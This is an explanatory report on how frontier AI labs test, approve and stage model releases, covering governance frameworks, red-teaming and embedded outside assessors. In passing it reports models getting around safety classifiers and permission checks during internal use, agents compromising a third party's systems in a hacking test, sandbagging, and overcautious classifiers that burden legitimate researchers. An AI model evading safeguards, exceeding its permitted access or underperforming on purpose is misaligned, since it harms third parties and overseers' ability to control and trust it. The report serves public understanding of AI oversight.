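# Fast Decisions or Wide Review: How Frontier AI Labs Choose When to Release a Model

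## What a release decision is

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A release decision is the decision that a new model is safe enough for people outside the lab to use, and that it can be released. Labs make this decision whether they offer the model to a few selected users, to all their customers or to anyone who wants to download it.

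The judgement rests on tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a sequence in which a developer evaluates a model's risks and uses the results to inform a decision to release it if the risks seem acceptable. Some regulatory frameworks also require the company to give its reasons for going ahead. But test results rarely settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's safety report on its November model and concluded that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides more or less by feel whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. He thinks this mostly produces good decisions. Based on the same report, he agreed with Anthropic's call on biological weapons but disputed its call on the model's autonomy. If test results leave that much room for judgement, it matters a good deal who decides and whom they have listened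 to.

### What a lab can release, and what it can take back

A lab makes a release decision when it updates an existing model as well as when it releases a new one, though updates get less attention. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and updated two models already in use a month later. OpenAI's safety report on that update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on factual errors, users under 18, obeying restrictions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

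Whether the lab can undo the release depends mainly on how people get the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the lab controls, and customers send requests to it through an app or an API, a connection for other companies' software. The lab can monitor how people use the model, change it or cut off users. A lab can instead publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model, change it and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes a range of options that the researcher Irene Solaiman laid out in 2023. It runs from fully closed models, through staged and hosted access, to downloadable weights and full openness, and the developer gives up control as openness increases.

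A lab can also move along that range without choosing to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A lab can recall a hosted model only while the weights are secure.

Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a lab can switch off a hosted model after release. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful models. The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access for everybody. It announced the return of general access on June 30. In the meantime, customers who had built work around the models had to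 do without them. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people did with it while they had access. But it lets a lab cut short a mistake with a hosted model, which is impossible once the weights are published, and this is one reason to review hosted releases more lightly.

### From training to monitoring

Labs differ in the details, but the usual order is training, internal deployment, evaluations, red-teaming, safeguards, approval, staged release and monitoring. Two model families from 2026, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, illustrate these steps.

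The model first learns from a very large body of data, and the lab then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Engineers save snapshots of the unfinished model, so testing can start before training ends. A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which testers can use to see what the model could do for somebody who had got past the safeguards.

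Things can go wrong before a model is released. In what OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) compromised a third party's systems while running a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to tighten isolation and monitoring, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides, already covered risks before release. Under this policy, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

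Next, the lab deploys the model internally, which means its own staff and systems start using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of Astra. It tests whether the model keeps to what people intend. Internal use also provides evidence about a model's behaviour. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 at work inside the company, it found that the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in rare cases. Anthropic put all such misbehaviour at under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Outsiders see little of this stage. Labs increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that these uses face limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds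 that public scrutiny pushes companies to fix faults in released models, but that they face no comparable pressure over models only they use. A reviewer who first sees the model shortly before release therefore arrives after the lab has already made the consequential decision to use it internally.

Evaluations measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that version too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it compromised both. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra was its first model to reach the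 Critical level for cybersecurity.

A red team, made up of people and sometimes AI systems, attacks a model to find its faults before others do. Before the June release of Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, roughly a single trick that opens up everything the safeguards should block. They found none in over 1,000 hours. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The outsiders' failure to find a jailbreak is decent evidence that the safeguards are strong, but it is limited by what those particular testers were able to do.

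The lab then builds safeguards against what testers have found, or strengthens the ones it has. Some are part of the model itself. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Others work around the model. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that spot risky requests and hand them to a weaker model. The red team then has to attack the new safeguards, so labs often go back and forth between stages rather than completing them in order.

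At approval, whoever has the authority reviews the evidence and decides whether to release the model, hold it, or send it back for more work. Labs often release an approved model in stages, widening access in steps with a check before each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that starting with a small group of users gives the lab time to notice problems and limits the harm they do. The steps vary in length. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied the risks between releases. Astra went to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Serious research on a model's effects in society takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A step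 of a few days may therefore catch an obvious failure but will probably miss one that develops slowly.

Stages can also differ by user instead of by date, so a release decision can specify who gets a model and with what safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

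Monitoring goes on for as long as the model is in use. OpenAI runs automatic checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users use Astra with tools. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days so that it could look for new attacks. Monitoring gives a lab a chance to find problems that everyone missed before release, but the lab can't monitor weights that other people run on their own machines.

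### Time, contributors and vetoes

When critics call a release rushed, they may mean that testing lasted too few days, that the lab consulted too few people, or that the people who objected had no power to stop it, and each of these complaints has a different remedy.

Time is the period between having a model to test and deciding whether to release it. Contributors are the people who supply information for that decision. The breadth of the review is the number of contributors and the range of their knowledge and interests. A veto is the power to stop a release, which is more than a right to be heard.

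The time a release decision takes, the number of people who contribute to it and the number who can veto it can vary independently. Suppose a lab has finished a model. Sixty people from inside and outside the company each test a different part from Monday to Thursday and write their findings into one document. On Friday the head of research reads it and decides alone. This is a fast decision with many contributors and one veto. If five department heads could each block the release on Friday, there would be more vetoes but no more time or information. If the head of research still decided alone but only three people tested the model, the review would be narrower but just as fast. If the lab kept the sixty testers and the single decider but waited three months for a trial with a few customers, only the time would change.

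Real labs mix them in similar ways. More than 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, a model released in spring 2024, but OpenAI (2024) left the final decision with the company's leadership, under the board's oversight. Anthropic says that its outside evaluators' findings contribute to its decision to launch, but does not promise them a larger role. OpenAI (2025) also gives a committee of its board a veto, in the form of authority to delay a major release over safety concerns.

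Time is the easiest of the three to measure from outside and perhaps the easiest to misread, because the length of a delay doesn't show how the lab used it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, and it says it spent that time on engineering work to strengthen and test protections. Another lab could spend the same number of weeks waiting for a meeting.

### Two ways to be wrong

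A release decision can be wrong in two ways. The lab can release a model that it should have held back (a missed fault), or it can hold back a model that was safe to release (a false alarm).

The harm from a missed fault falls partly on users and partly on people who never used the model. If a criminal uses a model with Astra's skills to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer first. The lab suffers later, through damage to its reputation and perhaps in court, and its losses may well be smaller than the harm it let through. This gap is the basic reason not to leave the release decision to commercial instinct alone.

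When a lab holds back a model over a false alarm, it immediately loses sales and ground to rivals. Would-be users lose out too, including some who do protective work. Anthropic reports that its Mythos models have helped defenders secure critical software, and defenders who have to wait for such a model leave flaws open in the meantime. These losses are hard to see because an unreleased model has no track record. The effects of withdrawing Fable 5 in June are similarly hard to assess. The government feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and then relented. Nobody can show whether the pause prevented an attack.

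Labs have made the choice between speed and caution easier by releasing models with strict safeguards. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it set the model's classifiers to be overcautious, and for the time being most biology and chemistry questions went to a weaker model. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, but that is little comfort to a working biologist. The approach let the release go ahead, but it shifted much of the burden of caution from the lab to people with legitimate questions in those fields.

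Raising the bar for release without better information reduces missed faults but adds false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. An extra veto by itself raises the bar because it can only block a release. Better information can reduce both errors at once. Opinions differ on whether more people or more time actually provide better information, and on how much delay they add.

One view is that a small team with clear authority should decide, because it can act quickly, knows the model well and can be held accountable. Another is that many people with different knowledge and interests should examine the model and be able to object before release, because a few insiders will miss faults that others would see. A third is that the decision should be quick when a mistake would be small and easy to reverse, but slow and widely reviewed when a mistake would be serious or permanent.

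## Who tests a model and who approves its release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Staff and outsiders test the model, an internal group makes a recommendation, and the board can step in. At Anthropic, two executives have shared the decision. Neither company gives its outside testers a vote.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

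OpenAI's rules are in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company has published other rules since, but in May 2026 it still described this framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, set in advance, at which OpenAI suspects a dangerous capability. The staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as an attack by expert red-teamers, a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organization. The scores don't bind the group, which also considers how sound the tests were.

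If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose different ones. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk, so a member who wants another month of open-ended testing has to show why a narrower test wouldn't be enough.

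The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a person the chief executive has designated. This one person accepts or rejects it, decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and decides whether to release the model. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members. Members serve for a year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who presses an unwelcome objection depends on leadership to keep the job.

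OpenAI promises to document the reports that the group receives, the group's decisions and the reasons for them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, so they could find out if an executive overrode the group. They can also report breaches of the framework. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons, though it may redact them.

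The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the executives. Its members can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could also delay a release, a power not included in the framework, and that leadership would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. The power to delay is more useful than the power to reverse, because nobody can reverse a release of weights. But directors can only delay a release they hear about in time, so much depends on how early and frank the briefing is.

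Some releases skip most of this process. The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to agents that substantially advance what AI can do (even if only staff will use them), and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It applies to a smaller update only if the update is unexpectedly capable. Smaller models derived from one that OpenAI has already cleared will ordinarily need no new safeguards. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group has the final say here, and this power may be important because a release outside the framework never gets a recommendation.

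The early steps can go very fast. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI did not name the people who made the judgment. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model. Few critics of fast decisions would object to this one, since it restricted a model instead of releasing it.

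OpenAI went further that month in letting staff halt work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. These teams can pause a training run before debating whether it's necessary, a power the Safety Advisory Group lacks over releases. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together.

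### Who answers for the risk in law

OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but covers smaller disasters. The Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer framework includes the risk that a model contributes substantially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The newer framework also includes harmful manipulation, for instance in elections. OpenAI dropped that risk from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 and thinks monitoring after release handles it better than testing before release.

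The section on responsibility for risk names companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and is responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice, and its directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not say whether those directors could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves a release. Regulators in California and the EU now each have a company to hold accountable, but who decides on a release has not changed.

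The newer rules help anyone who wants to reopen a release decision later. OpenAI has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If a reviewer sees one of those conditions occur, they can cite the company's own reasoning, which is easier than arguing that the release was a mistake from the start. In the EU, OpenAI also checks every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update.

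Outside experts have a weaker role in both documents. OpenAI "may" ask them for input, and the Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and the evaluation is "available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group treats any independent opinion it gets as one part of the evidence.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and changes often. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the fifth version since February, when the policy stopped committing the company to the same safeguards regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic now relies heavily on written arguments. In a Risk Report, it describes what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and what safeguards it has in place. It then estimates the overall risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify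 that risk. It publishes the report with some redactions.

Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in its previous policy, which applied until February 2026. Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and settled any questions about releasing it. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision, the evidence and the feedback they had received with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

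The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. Under the earlier rules, the two executives had to inform the trustees but did not need their consent. The trustees could therefore influence a release only indirectly, through the directors they had chosen, and directors who disliked a decision would have had to overrule the chief executive. The main difference from OpenAI is that Anthropic's safety officer took part in the decision, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

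Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. It plans to have at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" reviewer examine each report once its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once the automation of AI research has probably caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already reviewed the August 2026 report's section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

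METR published that disagreement on November 5, almost four months after the date it concerned. METR had seen a private version of the report and may well have told Anthropic sooner, but the public learned of the disagreement long after it could have affected any decision about the July models. A review on this schedule isn't a check on the release at hand, though it can improve the next decision and perhaps make executives more careful about what they write.

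### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large US developers published their own frameworks in 2025, which vary in how clearly they identify who approves a release. Under Microsoft's fairly clear framework, published that February, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, and those officers or their delegates make the final decision.

Google DeepMind's framework from the same month assigned approval of its response to a dangerous capability to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, so it is hard to tell which body would decide in a given case. Meta's framework referred to "senior-level decision-makers", which could describe many people at a company of that size. xAI's framework from August 2025 made "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, but a risk owner may not have the authority to hold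 back a model. After a bad release, a journalist or a court could identify the people who approved it much more easily from Microsoft's wording than from Meta's.

### What outside testers get to see

Labs invite several kinds of outsiders to test a model before release. For o3, a model from April 2025, OpenAI worked with the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and with three private organizations: METR, the security firm Pattern Labs, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI listed these testers in its answers for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also credited the two governments' testers with concrete improvements to its systems.

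OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest account of how outside testing works. The company often gives an outside team a model and a type of risk to test for, and the team uses its own methods. Before the release of GPT-5, different teams tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or got around oversight, how well it could plan laboratory work, and how good it was at hacking.

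At other times the outsiders check OpenAI's own experiments. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, a step it couldn't take back, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. Few organizations outside the big labs have the equipment for such a test, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This is a good example of wide review that takes a modest amount of time.

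OpenAI also asks individual specialists for their judgement. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts tested a helpful-only version on biological scenarios they had devised. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. People who work in laboratories are well placed to notice when a correct answer isn't useful, which a standard test can miss.

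The version testers get matters as much as who they are, since safeguards can hide what a model can do. OpenAI therefore gave versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards to the teams working on hacking and biology. It let several other teams read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

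Testers also need the model early enough. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints, or snapshots of an unfinished model, since GPT-4, and for o3 it provided both early checkpoints and launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the lab's own staff are using the model, and many depend on how the company monitors and controls the model, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Both accounts can be true, because a checkpoint provided well before launch may still come after internal use has begun.

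OpenAI's account sets no standard length for these tests. It says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts free access to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Even when payment doesn't depend on results, an assessor still hopes for the next contract, so refusing payment gives METR some independence. But it still needs the labs' goodwill to get access to their models.

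OpenAI strictly limits what outside assessors can publish. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. Under one excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from the version that OpenAI has made generally available. A tester who finds a serious fault in an early checkpoint can tell OpenAI immediately, but needs its permission to tell anyone else before the release, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI has approved a number of outside reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1, but those reports don't show what it turned down.

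METR has tried separating its work from releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when new models come out. This removes the rush before a launch and covers models that only staff use, but a lab could release a new model between rounds.

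### Assessors inside the labs

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside their companies. In September, Anthropic had committed to stronger independent assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic the same month by pledging employee-level access as well.

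Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of how it builds its models. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and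 Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them.

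Redaction can remove much of the evidence from a report even when the assessor is free to state its conclusions. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its terms were broader, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have read the evidence differently.

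OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, each with a task of its own:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, whether training encourages this and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards. Another test of OpenAI's monitoring is due to follow.
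- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent review, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the role looks a lot like contract work to him. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

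Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to their raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves which people Transluce sends, and pays for computing and equipment but not for the work. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other private information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that are only in internal use. Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

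One term gives the Safety and Security Committee Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and lets Transluce's staff take disputes to the committee themselves. The committee can delay a release, so Transluce can reach people with real power without relying on the executives who want to launch. The committee doesn't have to act on what it reads, but it will have evidence that didn't come from management, and without such evidence a board is in a poor position to object to anything.

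The other assessors have negotiated similar rights to explain what they were not allowed to see or publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Apollo Research can't use what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering.

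OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. In September, it included time to fix problems among seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies this time because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. With a model release, however, the same delay can mean that customers start using the model before they learn of its problems.

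Critics mostly object that this is less than Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad the programme exists. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that gives broader access.

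The assessors are additional contributors, but their published terms don't give any of them the power to stop a release. OpenAI has asked them to concentrate on models in training and internal use. As of early December 2026, the arrangements at the two labs compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, using evidence from staff and invited outsiders | Staff and outside evaluators |
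| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy that applied until February 2026; Anthropic calls its current governance commitments similar |
| Who can veto | The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release | The board, through its general authority over the executives; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board but had no veto of its own under the earlier policy |
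| Who outside the company sees the model | US and UK government testers, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and other invited experts | METR, SecureBio, Accenture, the UK's AI Security Institute and paid jailbreak testers |

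## The case for small teams with authority to decide

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, final approval has rested with one or two executives. People who favour small teams would keep it there and keep the group around those executives small. They think a few people who know the model well should gather the evidence, ask for advice where they need it, and then decide without anyone else having to agree. They may worry about dangerous models as much as anybody, but they doubt that a larger group would catch more problems, and they think the extra time it takes is itself a drawback.

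### One person to hold responsible

When one named person approves a release, that person knows they will take the blame if it goes wrong, so they have a strong reason to read the test results closely and ask awkward questions. In a committee of twelve, each member can assume that somebody else checked the hacking tests, and can say after a failure that they had only one vote.

But a decider is only accountable to people who can find out what happened and act on it. For a chief executive, that mostly means the board, which gets much of its information from the chief executive. Concentrated power can also make the information that subordinates pass up less reliable. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, studied top executives at eight microcomputer firms and found that office politics grew out of centralized power. Autocratic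 chief executives played politics themselves and provoked it among their subordinates. In a lab run like that, a head of testing might well hesitate to pass on bad news. Accountability is a good reason to make one person responsible for the decision, but it doesn't justify limiting who examines the model first.

### Knowing the model

The people who trained a model have watched it fail for months. They know which test scores are flukes and which safeguard they patched last week, while an outside tester with three weeks of access has to learn all this. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, an OpenAI engineering manager said the company released products quickly because it ran ChatGPT like a small independent startup and kept it close to the research staff. The applied engineering team had grown from about 6 people to 130 in two and a half years, so OpenAI was trying to keep the habits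 of a small team as it got bigger. The manager's account is little evidence of whether the products were safe.

Engineers can also know a chatbot well without knowing how people will use it, and they may have no idea which of its answers would help a poisoner or a con artist. They have put years into the model and often own shares in the company, so they have reasons to read an ambiguous result generously. A lab needs their knowledge, but it can have them give evidence and let somebody else decide.

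### The cost of coordination

A group of n people contains n(n-1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and fifteen form 105. Any two people may need to talk or settle a disagreement, and they may misunderstand each other. If everyone has to reach a common view, meetings soon take up time people could have spent testing.

Giving more reviewers a veto makes it more likely that a safe model will be held back. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model. If any one of them can block the release, five reviewers will hold the model back about 23% of the time and fifteen about 54% of the time. Real reviewers talk to each other and read the same reports, so their mistakes overlap and the true figures would be lower, but the risk would still rise with each added veto.

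The formula gives the number of possible conversations, but a lab can arrange a review so that most of them never happen. If sixty testers write in one document and one person reads it, the lab needs sixty lines of communication instead of 1,770. That person still has to read sixty reports, which is worthwhile only if the extra reports improve the judgement. The coordination argument is therefore strong against adding vetoes or requiring agreement, but much weaker against adding testers.

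### What only real use reveals

The fourth argument is for releasing a system and watching what happens, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks people learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one. On this view, a long review before each release delays the evidence that reviewers need.

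OpenAI offered new evidence for this in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks exposed failures the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and improved its safeguards before letting staff use the model again. Its conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do is hard to dispute.

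However, OpenAI found these failures during internal deployment, when the model had few users and the company was monitoring it closely and could stop it. This is a good reason to start with a small deployment, but it doesn't show that a few people should decide when to release a model to everyone.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research for several years, disputed the history in the company's explanation, which presented the cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 as a product of the older way of thinking. He replied that the release was already iterative, since OpenAI shared what it had learned at each stage, and that the caution was justified, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. If he is right, a lab can learn from use and still review each step carefully. Even with careful review, learning from use has limits.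 It works best when the lab can reverse a release and when faults come to light, but someone using a model to plan an attack will try to hide it.

### Eisenhardt's fast deciders

The research most useful to this side is about computer companies in the 1980s. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines how executives decide quickly in an industry where information is often wrong or out of date by the time they get it. In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt's team studied eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. Each chief executive named some recent major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product, and the researchers traced one or two per firm. They interviewed every member of the top management team about who did what and when, then combined the accounts into a timeline for each decision.

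Four of the firms made their decisions within four months, while the other four took between 6 and 18 months. Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months.

Eisenhardt found that teams that decided fast used more information than slow ones. Many researchers at the time had assumed that fast deciders used less information, considered fewer options and left the choice to a powerful boss. The fast teams tracked orders, cash, stock and engineering progress daily or weekly, and typically had two or three regular meetings a week about operations. The slow teams had less of this current information, and one of them spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

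The fast teams also considered more options and weighed them side by side. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap was short of cash and negotiated with several possible partners while also looking into bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When its first-choice partner pulled out, Zap quickly made a deal with the second. The whole decision took three months. The slow teams considered at most two options per decision, and three of the four considered them one at a time. One team spent nine months on a single plan and, when it collapsed, needed five more months to find another.

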